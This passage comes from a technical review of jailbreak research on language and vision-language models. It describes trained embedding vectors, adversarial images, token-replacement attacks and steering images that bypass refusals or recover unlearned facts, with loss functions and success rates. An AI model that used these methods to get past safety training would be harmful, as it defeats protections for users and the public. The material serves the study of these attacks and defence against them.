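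In the tests, the researchers also put the target phrase into the context after the trained vectors and let the model continue from there. A reply that already begins with "Sure, here is" is more likely to go on complying, so the vectors may not account for all of the compliance. This matters less for the count taken when the phrase first appeared, because by then the vectors had made the model produce it.

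A separate toxicity classifier supports the main result for most of the models. It rated text from Llama 2, Llama Guard and Mistral as significantly more toxic under attack, but found no significant change for Vicuna. The responses also became more predictable (lower perplexity), which suggests that the vectors didn't simply break the models, although repetitive text can also lower perplexity. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

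### Recovering facts a model was supposed to forget

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked models that had undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. One was a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. Schwinn and colleagues then trained vectors to make the unlearned model begin its response with a phrase like "Certainly", with the target chosen not to contain the answer. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the unlearned model named Sarah and Tom before the attack, but Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger during it.

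The best attack recovered 25.5% of the answers from the model's ordinary output. Reading out text from intermediate layers as well raised the figure to 30.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original model's 34.5%, because the attack had 100 attempts at each question and the original model had one. Drawing 100 random responses from the unlearned model, without any attack, recovered 27.8%. Combining sampling with trained vectors recovered 38.2%, more than the original model. Unlearning is unlikely to have added knowledge about Harry Potter, so the extra attempts probably explain the higher score.

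When the attack had triggered its target phrase, 9.7% of individual responses were correct, compared with 3.6% for random sampling. The vectors therefore made the forgotten answers easier to elicit, but much of the headline figure came from the number of attempts.

In a second test, the researchers taught Llama 2 the invented facts in the TOFU benchmark, then applied two unlearning methods. Word overlap with the correct answers scored 0.26–0.28 under ordinary prompting and 0.49–0.54 under attack. The model couldn't get invented facts from general knowledge, so this is better evidence that information remained in the weights. However, the score also rewards familiar phrasing, and it too is cumulative.

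The Harry Potter attack recovered fewer answers from the ordinary output when it used more vectors, falling from 25.5% with one universal vector to 16.4% with 20. Universal vectors also did better than vectors trained for a single question. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a search with enough freedom can force the opening phrase without making a useful answer follow. The same could happen with visual tokens, which have far more numbers to train. In the jailbreak tests on Llama 2, lower loss was associated with more toxic responses, so the loss is a useful guide, but the full reply still needs to be checked.

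### Vectors that stand in for an image

*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to vision-language models. Its defence, SafeMLLM, alternates between attacking a model and retraining it to refuse. The attack step surrounds each harmful request $x$ with two blocks of eight free vectors each. The block $P^h$ goes before the request, where these models put the image. The block $P^t$ goes after it, replacing the trained nonsense suffix that GCG, a well-known search over text, appends. The attack uses no image, so neither the encoder nor the projector has to run.

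For each request, GPT-4-turbo wrote a compliant opening $c$ and a refusal $r$. The first part of the objective is the familiar target loss, summed over the requests in a batch:

$$L_{\text{target}} = -\sum_{n} \log p(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)$$

This makes the compliant opening more likely, but the refusal may remain likely enough for the model to produce it anyway. Lowering the refusal's probability directly has a drawback: Yin and colleagues warn that it can push the model into meaningless text. They added a contrastive loss instead:

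$$L_{\text{contra}} = -\sum_{n} \log \sigma\big(\log p(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) - \log p(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Because $\sigma(\log a - \log b) = a/(a+b)$, each term measures the compliant reply's share of the two replies' combined probability. The gradient shrinks toward zero once the compliant reply is much more likely than the refusal.

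The contrastive loss alone can be almost zero even when the model will produce neither the compliant opening nor the refusal, for example when their probabilities are $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-25}$. The target loss corrects for this by requiring the compliant opening to be likely in absolute terms. The full objective is a weighted sum of the two losses.

The experiments fit this account. On the 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the full objective raised the probability of the compliant openings early in training, while the contrastive loss alone did not. Without the target loss, the models later produced strings of word fragments. However, Yin and colleagues had removed that loss from both the attack and the retraining step, so the attack may not be the cause.

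The guarantee that a token attack is at least as strong as an image attack doesn't apply here, because eight vectors can't copy all the tokens of an image. There is only indirect evidence that they can substitute for one. It comes from leaving out one block of vectors during safety training and then attacking the finished model with a trained image. Without the front block, the image attack succeeded against InstructBLIP-13B on 23% of requests. It succeeded on 1% without the rear block and on none with both blocks. So for InstructBLIP, training against the front vectors helped protect the model from image attacks. For MiniGPT-4 (5% against 2%) and LLaVA (1% against 0%), the differences were too small to mean much.

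### Replacing the vectors with an actual image

Yin and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative, which is to train an adversarial image in place of the front vectors and keep the eight vectors after the request. A further variant added trained changes to the image and text representations at several layers of the language model. They measured the time for one round of attack and retraining, the memory, and how often a separate image attack succeeded against the finished model:

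| Model | What the attack step trained | Seconds per round | GPU memory (GB) | Later image attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | An image and 8 vectors | 84.4 | 32.9 | 5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Representations at several layers | 55.7 | 31.9 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16 vectors | 20.7 | 30.3 | 6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | An image and 8 vectors | 263.6 | 66.1 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Representations at several layers | 192.4 | 64.2 | 3 |
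| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 16 vectors | 38.7 | 57.5 | 0 |

The last column shows how often a different attack jailbroke the model after it had been trained against either the vectors or an image, so lower is better. That attack used one image trained on 25 requests and tested on 100 others, so the gap between 5% and 6% is a single request. Training against the vectors therefore protected the model about as well as training against an image, and it took a quarter of the time on the smaller model and a seventh on the larger. It saved much less memory, 8% on the smaller model and 13% on the larger.

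Yin and colleagues attribute the time saved mainly to using fewer tokens, not just to skipping the encoder. An image puts 576 tokens into the language model at every step of the attack, while a block of free vectors puts in eight. The middle rows support this explanation, since the variant there searches over internal representations instead of pixels but keeps the image tokens in the input and is still slow. An attack that trained all 576 visual tokens would probably lose much of the speed advantage.

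Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, came closer to attacking a full set of visual tokens. They kept the image and searched for a change $\delta$ to the embeddings of the image and the text together:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \log p(y_r \mid h(x, t) + \delta)$$

Here $h(x,t)$ is the embedded input and $y_r$ is a harmful reply that safety training should teach the model to reject. As in SafeMLLM, Weng and colleagues used the attack in adversarial safety training, this time on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. They also built a version that changes pixels. The two versions differ in more than the encoder because the latent one can also alter the user's words, so a difference in their results can't show what the visual tokens contribute.

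### Latent and pixel attacks on diffusion models

*GPO-V* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison on a different type of model, a diffusion vision-language model. This type of model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many rounds, rather than writing its answer from left to right. Each prediction can draw on both earlier and later parts of the answer.

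This makes a compliant opening a poor target. When Pan and colleagues forced such openings on two diffusion models, LLaDA-V still complied with only 9–11% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and LaViDA with less than 2%. They describe two ways these models refuse. In immediate refusal, the model fills the answer with end markers from the back, leaving room only for a short apology. In progressive refusal, it starts to comply but turns to a refusal in later rounds.

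Their attack therefore works on the whole answer. One part of the loss lowers the probability of refusal words at every position. The other raises the probability of chosen connecting words, called anchors, at fixed positions. If $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, $y[i]$ is the word at the position of the $i$-th anchor and $v$ is everything visible to the model, this second part is

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y[i] = a_i \mid v)$$

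With both parts, the attack succeeded on 81–93% of AdvBench requests for LLaDA-V and 82–89% for LaViDA. Either part alone succeeded much less often. A search with the usual target phrase would have made these models look robust only because its objective was poorly chosen.

By default, Pan and colleagues ran the attack in what they call latent space, meaning the output of the vision encoder. They trained a change to the image's encoded features, one step before the tokens, and the projector then turned the altered features into visual tokens. This lets the attacker use features that no image could make the encoder produce, but the tokens are still limited to those the projector can produce.

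On LLaDA-V, the latent attack succeeded on 86.4% of requests, and the same attack on pixels succeeded on 82.8%. On LaViDA, the rates were 85.6% and 85.1%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the choice between latent and pixel space mostly affects how fast the search converges, with the pixel attack needing more steps.

The gap is less certain than these figures suggest, because the two latent results seem to come from different settings. The LLaDA-V result matches the paper's main result with one anchor setting, while the LaViDA result matches the main result with two. The latent attack reached 93.2% on LLaDA-V with two anchor settings and 82.3% on LaViDA with one. It would lead by 10.4 points on LLaDA-V if all the pixel runs used two, but the pixel attack would lead by 2.8 points on LaViDA if they all used one.

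The test of success was also fairly lenient. Graders scored each response from 0 to 10, and a 6 counted as a success, although the scoring guide describes 4 to 6 as a partial jailbreak and reserves 7 to 9 for one that basically succeeds. GPT-4o, the automatic grader, gave the pixel attack a higher average than the latent attack on both models (7.85 against 6.98 on LLaDA-V, and 8.08 against 7.88 on LaViDA), so it isn't clear that the latent attack was stronger. It did reach similar results with less computation. To attack a model without access to its gradients, the researchers went back to pixels, and images trained on another model succeeded 65–72% of the time.

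### Innocent training can produce similar vectors

Training can produce strange vectors even without an attacker's objective. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained vectors for a harmless purpose. Each vector represented a visual concept, such as a particular dog or a sombrero, and acted as a new word in a written prompt. The researchers used three models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images; OWL-v2, which finds objects in them; and a version of CLIP that classifies them.

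They started each vector $v$ at an existing word $w$, the anchor word, and limited how far it could move:

$$\|v - w\| \le \delta \, \min_{w' \ne w} \|w' - w\|$$

The minimum is the distance from the anchor word to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. When $\delta$ is below 0.5, the trained vector is always closer to the anchor word than to any other word. The full experiment covered 40 concepts, three models, ten anchor words and four values of $\delta$, for a total of 4,800 vectors.

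Performance stopped improving at $\delta = 0.5$, where a vector representing a new concept was still closest to the anchor word it had started from. Overall, unrelated anchor words worked as well as the concept's own name. For example, one vector next to "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

The trained vector took effect late in the network. Trabucco and colleagues trained a vector for "sombrero" next to the word "strawberry" and then truncated Stable Diffusion's text encoder at different layers. With only the early layers, the model drew strawberries. The representation gradually moved towards the sombrero and reached it by the last layer, the 24th.

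The vectors were also specific to one model. Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map between the word embeddings of each pair of models, using more than 40,000 shared words. Words held out of the fit worked nearly as well when mapped into another model as in their own, at least for generation and classification, but the trained vectors lost much of their performance. The map can therefore transfer ordinary meanings, but it loses something peculiar to the trained vectors. For these reasons, the researchers compare the vectors to adversarial perturbations of the text encoder.

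This makes it hard to recognise an attack by inspecting single vectors. A filter that translated each input vector into its nearest word would have returned "cat" for a vector that made the model draw a vase. Vectors that look adversarial may also come from harmless uses, such as generating pictures of one's own dog. However, the evidence comes from word vectors in text encoders, and none of the three models holds a conversation or refuses requests, so visual tokens in a language model may behave differently.

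### From training tokens to attacking a system

Later attacks have often targeted the visual tokens while changing only the pixels. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) describes a search for small pixel changes that push the encoder's output away from that of the original image. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes an attack on a robot controller built on a public vision-language model. The attack trains an image patch on the public model to disturb the tokens after the projector. The paper argues that attacking the encoder's features can waste effort on changes that the projector weakens or removes. The same argument applies to the latent version of GPO-V.

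*Forbid Your Attention* (2026) uses free vectors to help train an adversarial image. Its attack first trains an auxiliary prompt in the space of word vectors, then freezes the prompt and trains the image alongside it. The prompt makes the image more effective, but the attacker discards the prompt before using the image, so the finished attack doesn't require writing vectors into the target.

Schwinn, Yin, Weng and their colleagues ran the models themselves, so they had the gradients and could put vectors directly into the input. Their experiments show that someone who controls a few of a language model's input vectors can make it comply, or reveal facts it was supposed to have forgotten. The researchers didn't test whether an outsider could get that control.

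In split inference, an outsider without the gradients might still be able to alter the tokens as they pass between the two machines. *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies changes that need no training, such as shuffling the tokens, setting some to zero, adding noise or reversing their signs. Reversing the sign of a token $v$ moves it a distance of $2\|v\|$ but leaves its length unchanged, so a check on length alone wouldn't catch it. Crude changes like these mainly damage the model's understanding of the picture. To make the model give a particular answer, the attacker would normally need to train the tokens, which requires the gradients.

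## Experiments that turn trained tokens into images or text

An attacker who can't write vectors into a model can use a latent-space attack only by converting it into a real input with the same effect.

One way to do this has two steps. The attacker chooses target tokens $Z^*$ and then searches for an image whose tokens come close to them:

$$\min_{x'} \; D\big(g(x'), Z^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

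Here $D$ is a distance measure. The search needs gradients only through the encoder and projector, so it takes less compute than an attack that backpropagates through the language model. It also doesn't depend on what the user will ask, whereas an ordinary pixel attack minimizes the loss on the output for particular questions.

The drawback of $D$ is that it doesn't account for which errors affect the language model's output. Suppose a model complies whenever the first number of a token exceeds 0.9, regardless of the second number, and the target is $(1, 0)$. An image that produces $(0.8, 0)$ fails even though it is 0.2 away from the target, while an image that produces $(1, 3)$ works at a distance of 3. For any one question, the best image by output loss is therefore at least as good as the best image by distance. The two-step search can still work better in practice if it is easier to run,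 or if one image has to work with many questions.

The result also depends heavily on where the target comes from. An image can certainly produce the tokens of a real picture, though perhaps not within the pixel budget. Embeddings of a written sentence, or freely trained tokens, may be far from anything an image can produce.

### Training an image directly on the answers

The self-interpreting images of Zhang and colleagues are a good example of the direct method, because they act as soft prompts without any target tokens. For each of 15 photographs, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them with a chosen slant. With $t_i$ for a question and $y_i$ for its slanted answer, they solved

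$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid g(x+\delta), E(t_i)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 32/255$$

on 40% of the pairs and tested the image on the rest. They compared it with a clean image and with a clean image accompanied by a written instruction, which the attacker in this scenario couldn't add. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA's answers that had the desired property:

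| Property | Clean image | Written instruction | Trained image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 13 | 68 | 41 |
| Negative sentiment | 3 | 25 | 5 |
| In Spanish | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| In French | 0 | 8 | 31 |
| Informal | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Republican bias | 0 | 27 | 18 |
| Democratic bias | 0 | 37 | 15 |
| Contains spam | 0 | 9 | 33 |
| Contains the attacker's link | 0 | 9 | 25 |

The results in Zhang and colleagues' table vary, although they describe the images as comparable to written instructions for all the properties they tried. The images did better than the instructions where LLaVA mostly failed to follow the instruction, and worse on sentiment and politics. On InstructBLIP, images trained for negative sentiment produced fewer negative answers than clean images did (18% against 26%). On MiniGPT-4, the image and the instruction each produced Spanish about 80% of the time.

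ChatGPT, acting as judge, rated 96–98% of the answers as relevant to the question and the original photograph. It rated none as relevant when the researchers used Qi and colleagues' jailbreak method with the same limit on pixel changes. So the training on sensible answers preserved the picture's meaning, since keeping the pixel changes small didn't do so on its own.

The encoder's output, however, had changed a lot. For MiniGPT-4, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the trained and original images was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for pairs of unrelated photographs and 0.69 after ordinary alterations such as blurring or flipping. Although the trained images scored only slightly higher than unrelated photographs, the model described them correctly. Distance in the encoder's output poorly predicts what the language model will do, which is a problem for any attack that minimizes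 this distance.

These images also lost most of their effect under a smaller perturbation budget or JPEG compression. MiniGPT-4 gave positive answers 18% of the time for clean images and 44% for the stronger attack images. A budget of 16/255 reduced the latter share to 26%, and JPEG compression of the stronger images reduced it to 23%.

### Copying the tokens of another picture

The safest choice of target is the token sequence of a real image. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, used this for an attack they call TokRA, which makes a model see a different picture from the one a person sees. They resized a source and a target picture to the same shape, so that the $i$-th token of each covered the same region, and then searched for a pixel change that maximizes

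$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\; f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{tgt}})\big)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, and $S$ contains Qwen3-VL's main input and its three DeepStack additions, so the objective covers everything the language model receives from the image.

The test used 469 pairs of photographs. Replacement counted as complete if the model, in separate conversations, named the target's main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the source's object was present. At a budget of 4/255, where the changes are hard to see, TokRA achieved this for 38.2% of pairs. The model confirmed the target object in 80.6% of pairs, so it often reported both objects or named the wrong one. The rate of complete replacement was 8.7% at 2/255 and 72% at 16/255. Results for Qwen2.5-VL were similar, with a rate of 33.0% at 4/255.

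Even in successful cases, the model's description could mix the two pictures. In one case, the source showed a dog and the target a cat, and the model described the target's tabby lying on the source's sunlit stone steps.

For comparison, the researchers trained pixels directly to make the model answer one question with the name of the target object. That attack levelled off at about 24% for budgets of 4/255 and above. This suggests an advantage for the two-step method, but the comparison was uneven because the direct attack trained on only one question and its objective didn't include making the model deny the source object. Training also stopped as soon as the target word became the model's most likely answer, which may be why a larger budget didn't help. A direct attack trained on all three kinds of question would be a stronger baseline, as Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on many questions.

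An extra experiment casts doubt on the idea that closer tokens always make a better attack. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar repeated the search at 4/255 while aligning different sets of features:

| Features aligned | Complete replacement (%) | Target object confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main tokens only | 12.6 | 45.6 |
| DeepStack tokens only | 50.1 | 89.8 |
| All four sets, before their projection | 47.1 | 89.6 |
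| All four sets of tokens (TokRA) | 38.2 | 80.6 |

Leaving the main tokens out of the objective improved the attack. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that altering only the later entries changed none of Qwen3-VL's answers about colour, because they altered each entry separately, whereas a pixel change always affects all four. DeepStack takes its features from earlier encoder layers, and changing the output of those layers also changes the main tokens computed from it. The attack may have improved because the earlier layers are easier targets for the search.

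The third row also shows that targeting features before the projector worked better in this test than targeting the finished tokens. This result is relevant to the argument, made for attacks on robot controllers, that targeting those earlier features wastes effort.

On video, with changes limited to 1/255, or a single colour level, the attack achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of 128 pairs. The videos came from a different dataset, so easier material may partly explain the gap between video and still images. The attack also requires the model to sample exactly the frames that the attacker altered.

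On LLaVA-1.5, the search didn't converge within the allowed steps. Dimension counts can't explain this, because the target tokens came from a real image. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also used a single language model to judge all the answers and didn't check its judgments against people's.

An attack of this kind can do no more than the target picture would, so even a perfect copy of the picture's tokens won't jailbreak the model if the picture itself doesn't. The attacker benefits by disguising the picture. The same search could in principle target freely trained tokens, but the experiment didn't test this.

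### Writing an instruction into an image

*Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) looks up the embeddings of a harmful text request in the language model's word table and searches for an image whose tokens resemble them. LLaVA-1.5 produces 576 tokens from an image, so for a 12-token request the search matches only the last 12 and leaves the others free. The search starts from random noise, doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, and stops once the distance between the matched tokens and the request's embeddings falls below a preset threshold. The attacker needs the encoder, the projector and the word table, but not the rest of the language model.

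The finished image delivers the request through a channel where safety training may be weaker. Geng and colleagues tested it with no text at all and with harmless-looking helper text. The most effective helper text on the vision-language models asked for a detailed, list-style answer on behalf of a hypothetical character. They compared this with FigStep, an earlier attack that simply shows the model a picture of the written words. GPT-4 judged the replies, agreeing with human raters about 88% of the time, and a request counted as a success if any of five replies was harmful. These are the success rates on AdvBench, in per cent:

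| Model | Written request | Picture of the words | Trained image alone | Trained image and helper text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.6 | 71.6 | 27.5 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.7 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 81.3 |
| InternVL-13B | 8.5 | 40.0 | 30.9 | 53.5 |
| InternVL-34B | 4.3 | 45.3 | 42.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 1.3 | 75.8 | 59.2 | 76.3 |

The trained images clearly got past safeguards that stopped the written requests. The helper text contributed a lot on the 7B LLaVA model, but it wasn't enough without the image. When paired with the written request instead, it succeeded 36.6% of the time on the 7B model and 21.2% on the 13B model. Much of the difference between the two models seems to come from how well they read the image. Without helper text, the 7B model recognised the instruction in 42.7% of cases and the 13B model in 91.7%. The 7B model often described a colourful pattern instead.

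A plain picture of the words worked almost as well as the trained image on three of the five models, and it requires no access to any model's weights. The trained image contains no legible text for a filter to find, which may justify the extra effort against some systems.

Geng and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' direct attack, which succeeded on 37.6% of requests to the smaller LLaVA model and 35.0% to the larger. The trained image alone did worse than the direct attack on the smaller model and much better on the larger one. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it trained an image for each request, while the direct attack used one image for all of them.

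The attack's success depended heavily on the distance measure. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with no helper text, Euclidean distance alone gave a success rate of 1.8% and cosine similarity alone 2.4%, but combining them gave 27.5%. If the search could reach its target, Euclidean distance would be enough, because a distance of zero means the tokens are identical. The improvement therefore suggests that the search ends well short of the target, and that some approximations work much better than others. This fits the limits on realizable tokens, since the projector can produce very few vectors exactly.

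The attack also worked when the image carried only part of the request. When the researchers encoded all but the last three tokens of the request and typed those three as text, success on the larger LLaVA rose slightly, from 81.3% to 84.6%. The language model can apparently process a sentence that begins in visual tokens and ends in text.

### Turning visual tokens into words

In *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) turned visual tokens into text to attack the chat model LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, because searching over words is slow. They used a version of MiniGPT-4 that attaches a vision encoder and a projector to LLaMA-2 and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. They trained an image to jailbreak the combined model, then looked up the few words nearest to each of the image's visual tokens. By drawing one of these words for each position,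 they made several strings to append to a harmful request.

The experiment sorted AdvBench into nine categories of harm, using 15 requests from each for training and the rest for testing. Llama Guard 2 judged the replies. Averaged over the categories, the text succeeded on 85.0% of test requests and the image it came from on 80.1%. GCG averaged 75.2% and took 11.2 hours per category, while the new method took 0.37 hours.

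The 85% success rate after conversion shows that rounding visual tokens to words can leave an effective attack, at least on this model. The conversion may still have weakened the attack, because the text version had several strings to try, and the researchers credit part of its success to combining them. A fair measurement of the loss would compare one image with one string.

Niu and colleagues argue that their method works because the visual module keeps the trained vectors near real words. They think freely trained vectors drift to places where no word is close, so rounding them to words destroys their effect. To test this, they trained ordinary soft prompts without an image and rounded them in the same way. Their results by category give the soft prompts an average of 33.5% on test requests, far below their own method, as they predicted.

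The paper's direct evidence that the trained tokens are near words is much weaker. It reports an average cosine similarity between each trained vector and its nearest word of 0.47 for soft prompts and 5.02 for its own method, but a cosine can't exceed 1. If the calculation didn't divide by the vectors' lengths, the second figure could be large just because the visual tokens are long, which doesn't necessarily make them closer to words. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

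The result for another baseline, PEZ, is also evidence against their explanation. PEZ trains continuous vectors but computes the loss at the nearest real words throughout the search, so its final prompt consists of words the search has already tested, and rounding can't make it worse. Yet Niu and colleagues report that PEZ failed on every request. Being near real words therefore isn't enough, and something else about the image search may have helped, such as its starting point. Niu and colleagues began from a picture related to the category of harm and first adjusted it to match phrases about that category. When they started from a random picture instead, the text attack's average fell from 85.0% to 74.9%.

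The argument that CLIP's training on captioned images ensures that visual tokens correspond to words also has a gap. CLIP aligns images with the output of its own text encoder, which is a different space from LLaMA-2's word table. The projector that connects the two models is trained to produce tokens that help the language model write a good caption, whether or not each token lies near a word. A better test would give free vectors and visual tokens the same starting point, number of positions and number of sampled strings, and report a properly normalized similarity for both.

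### Replacing a steering vector with an image

A steering vector is another kind of latent intervention that requires access to a model's internals. To make one, researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting examples, such as refusing and complying, and average the difference in its internal activations. Adding that vector at a layer during use shifts the model's behaviour:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

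Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $v_\ell$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, looked for an image that has the same effect without anyone touching the activations. For a neutral image $x_0$ and a set of prompts $t$, they minimized

$$\sum_{t} \sum_{\ell} \lambda_\ell \, \big\| h_\ell(x', t) - \big(h_\ell(x_0, t) + \alpha v_\ell\big) \big\|^2$$

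where $\lambda_\ell$ weights the layers. The target here lies inside the language model, so this search has to backpropagate through part of it. The pixels could take any values.

The test offered the model two prepared answers to a question, one refusing and one complying, and measured the refusal's share of their combined probability. It is a measure of preference and shouldn't be read as an attack success rate, because the model never had to write a harmful answer. The same two researchers repeated the experiment with better-tuned steering vectors and different training settings (Balakrishnan and Phute (2025), in *VISOR++*). The table shows the average share of refusal on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent:

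| Study and aim | No steering | Written system prompt | Steering vector | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISOR, less refusal | 61.6 | 57.0 | 50.2 | 36.2 |
| VISOR++, less refusal | 64.3 | 69.8 | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| VISOR, more refusal | 61.6 | 78.5 | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| VISOR++, more refusal | 64.3 | 82.4 | 93.4 | 83.1 |

VISOR presents the image as far more effective than the vector at reducing refusal. That advantage disappeared with a better vector, and in VISOR++ the vector outperformed the image in both directions. On a second model, IDEFICS2, the image did better in both directions (23.1% against 30.0%, and 94.0% against 81.7%). Whether the conversion loses anything therefore depends on the model and on how much work the researchers put into the vector and the image.

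An image can score higher than the vector it was trained to imitate. A perfect imitation would score the same, but the image changes the model's activations at every layer, while the vector directly changes them only at chosen layers and positions. The image's errors can therefore happen to push the behaviour further in the desired direction, so a higher score isn't evidence of a more faithful conversion.

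Another result in VISOR++ suggests that its search for images was incomplete. A single image trained on both models together reduced LLaVA's refusal share to 35.3%, compared with 41.7% for the image trained on LLaVA alone. The LLaVA-only search, which used a different optimizer, could also have produced the joint image but ended with a less effective one.

VISOR images did little damage to unrelated abilities. On 14,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, LLaVA's accuracy was 49.1% with an ordinary image and 49.0% with a VISOR image.

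### When the model rounds its visual tokens

Some models treat images much more like text. Chameleon, an open model from Meta, uses an image tokenizer that encodes a picture as 1,024 vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The language model receives only the index numbers of those entries and looks up an embedding for each, as it does for words. An attacker who works through images can therefore choose only from a finite list at each position and loses the advantage of continuous visual tokens.

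Rounding also blocks the usual gradient-based search. A small pixel change normally leaves each vector nearest to the same entry as before, so the tokens don't change and the gradient is zero. When a change does push a vector over a boundary, its token switches abruptly to another.

To get round this, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, trained a small network to imitate the tokenizer smoothly. They call it a tokenizer shortcut, and they built two kinds. The embedding shortcut maps each of the encoder's vectors straight to a vector in the language model's input space. The one-hot shortcut maps it to a probability $p_k$ for each entry in the vocabulary, and the language model receives the weighted average of their embeddings:

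$$z = \sum_k p_k e_k$$

If one probability is close to 1, $z$ is close to the embedding of a real token. Otherwise, $z$ is a blend of embeddings that the ordinary tokenizer cannot produce.

With a shortcut in place, the researchers trained an image for each of 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, to make Chameleon-7B begin with a compliant phrase. They set no pixel budget. Then they removed the shortcut and gave the same images to the model through its real tokenizer. Without an attack, the model produced harmful answers to 2.5% of the requests. The success rates with the attack, in per cent, were:

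| Shortcut used in training | Shortcut left in place | Real tokenizer restored |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| One-hot | 71.3 | 47.5 |

This is the clearest measurement of conversion loss in any of these studies, because the model, requests and images are the same in both columns. The embedding shortcut lets the search use vectors that don't match any token, and rounding removes whatever made them work. The one-hot shortcut keeps the search closer to real tokens, and two thirds of its success remains after conversion.

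Rando and colleagues could control how close each blend came to a single token by making the probabilities sharper or more even. With the sharpest probabilities, the gradient almost vanished, and the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of requests with the shortcut and none without it. At moderate settings, the attack was still weak, but it worked almost as well with the real tokenizer as with the shortcut (24.4% against 25.6% in one case). The best compromise gave the results in the table. When the probabilities were more even than that, the attack succeeded on 46.8% of requests with the shortcut but only 7.8% with the real tokenizer, presumably because the search had come to depend on blends.

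The paper's headline success rate of 72.5% is for a universal image that the researchers trained on ten other requests through the embedding shortcut. They don't report how often that image succeeds with the real tokenizer. Every image trained for a single request through the same shortcut failed with the real tokenizer, so the 72.5% probably applies only to an attacker who can replace part of the model, not to one who can only upload a picture.

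The same caution applies to the comparison with text attacks. Rando and colleagues report that their images outperform GCG, a text attack that succeeded on 63.8% of requests. But GCG searches over real tokens, so it doesn't need the shortcut. Against an unmodified Chameleon, the best image attack reached only 47.5%. Rando and colleagues estimate that the images needed about a third as much computation as GCG per successful attack.

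The drop in attack success measured on Chameleon can't be assumed to apply to models like LLaVA-1.5, which pass continuous tokens to the language model without rounding them. The closest comparisons for those models come from VISOR, whose latent intervention isn't a set of visual tokens, and GPO-V, which trained its latent and pixel attacks separately instead of converting one into the other. Neither study measured the drop directly, which would require training LLaVA's 576 tokens freely, searching for the image that comes closest to them, and testing both on the same requests. A second image, trained directly for the output, would help explain any drop. If it succeeded where the converted image failed, the drop would come from choosing the wrong target tokens, and an attacker could avoid it by skipping the conversion.

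## Experiments on whether an attack carries over to other models

An attacker who can't get a target model's weights can train an attack on another model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers. This often works with image classifiers and has worked with text. In 2023, nonsense suffixes trained with GCG on open language models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar attempt with images, which found almost no transfer.

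"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" used more than 40 open models, mainly from Prismatic, a suite that combines different encoders, language models and training recipes so that researchers can vary one part at a time. For each of 30 models, the study trained universal images to make harmful answers likely across many requests. Claude 3 Opus judged whether the answers to new requests were both harmful and useful. The images always jailbroke the model they were trained on within 500 training steps, whether or not its language model had been through safety training. They didn't jailbreak any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model.

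Schaeffer and colleagues found that training an image against several models at once didn't help it transfer to other models, though this often helps with attacks on classifiers. They trained one image against eight models together, and repeated this with three different groups of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, in about as many steps as it takes to jailbreak one, but failed on every model outside that group.

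The attack transferred partially, and only between very closely related models. Four models started from the same encoder, language model and random projector, and differed only in that three had extra training data. An image trained on the model without the extra data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was trained on. More training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image trained on a model after one pass through its data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

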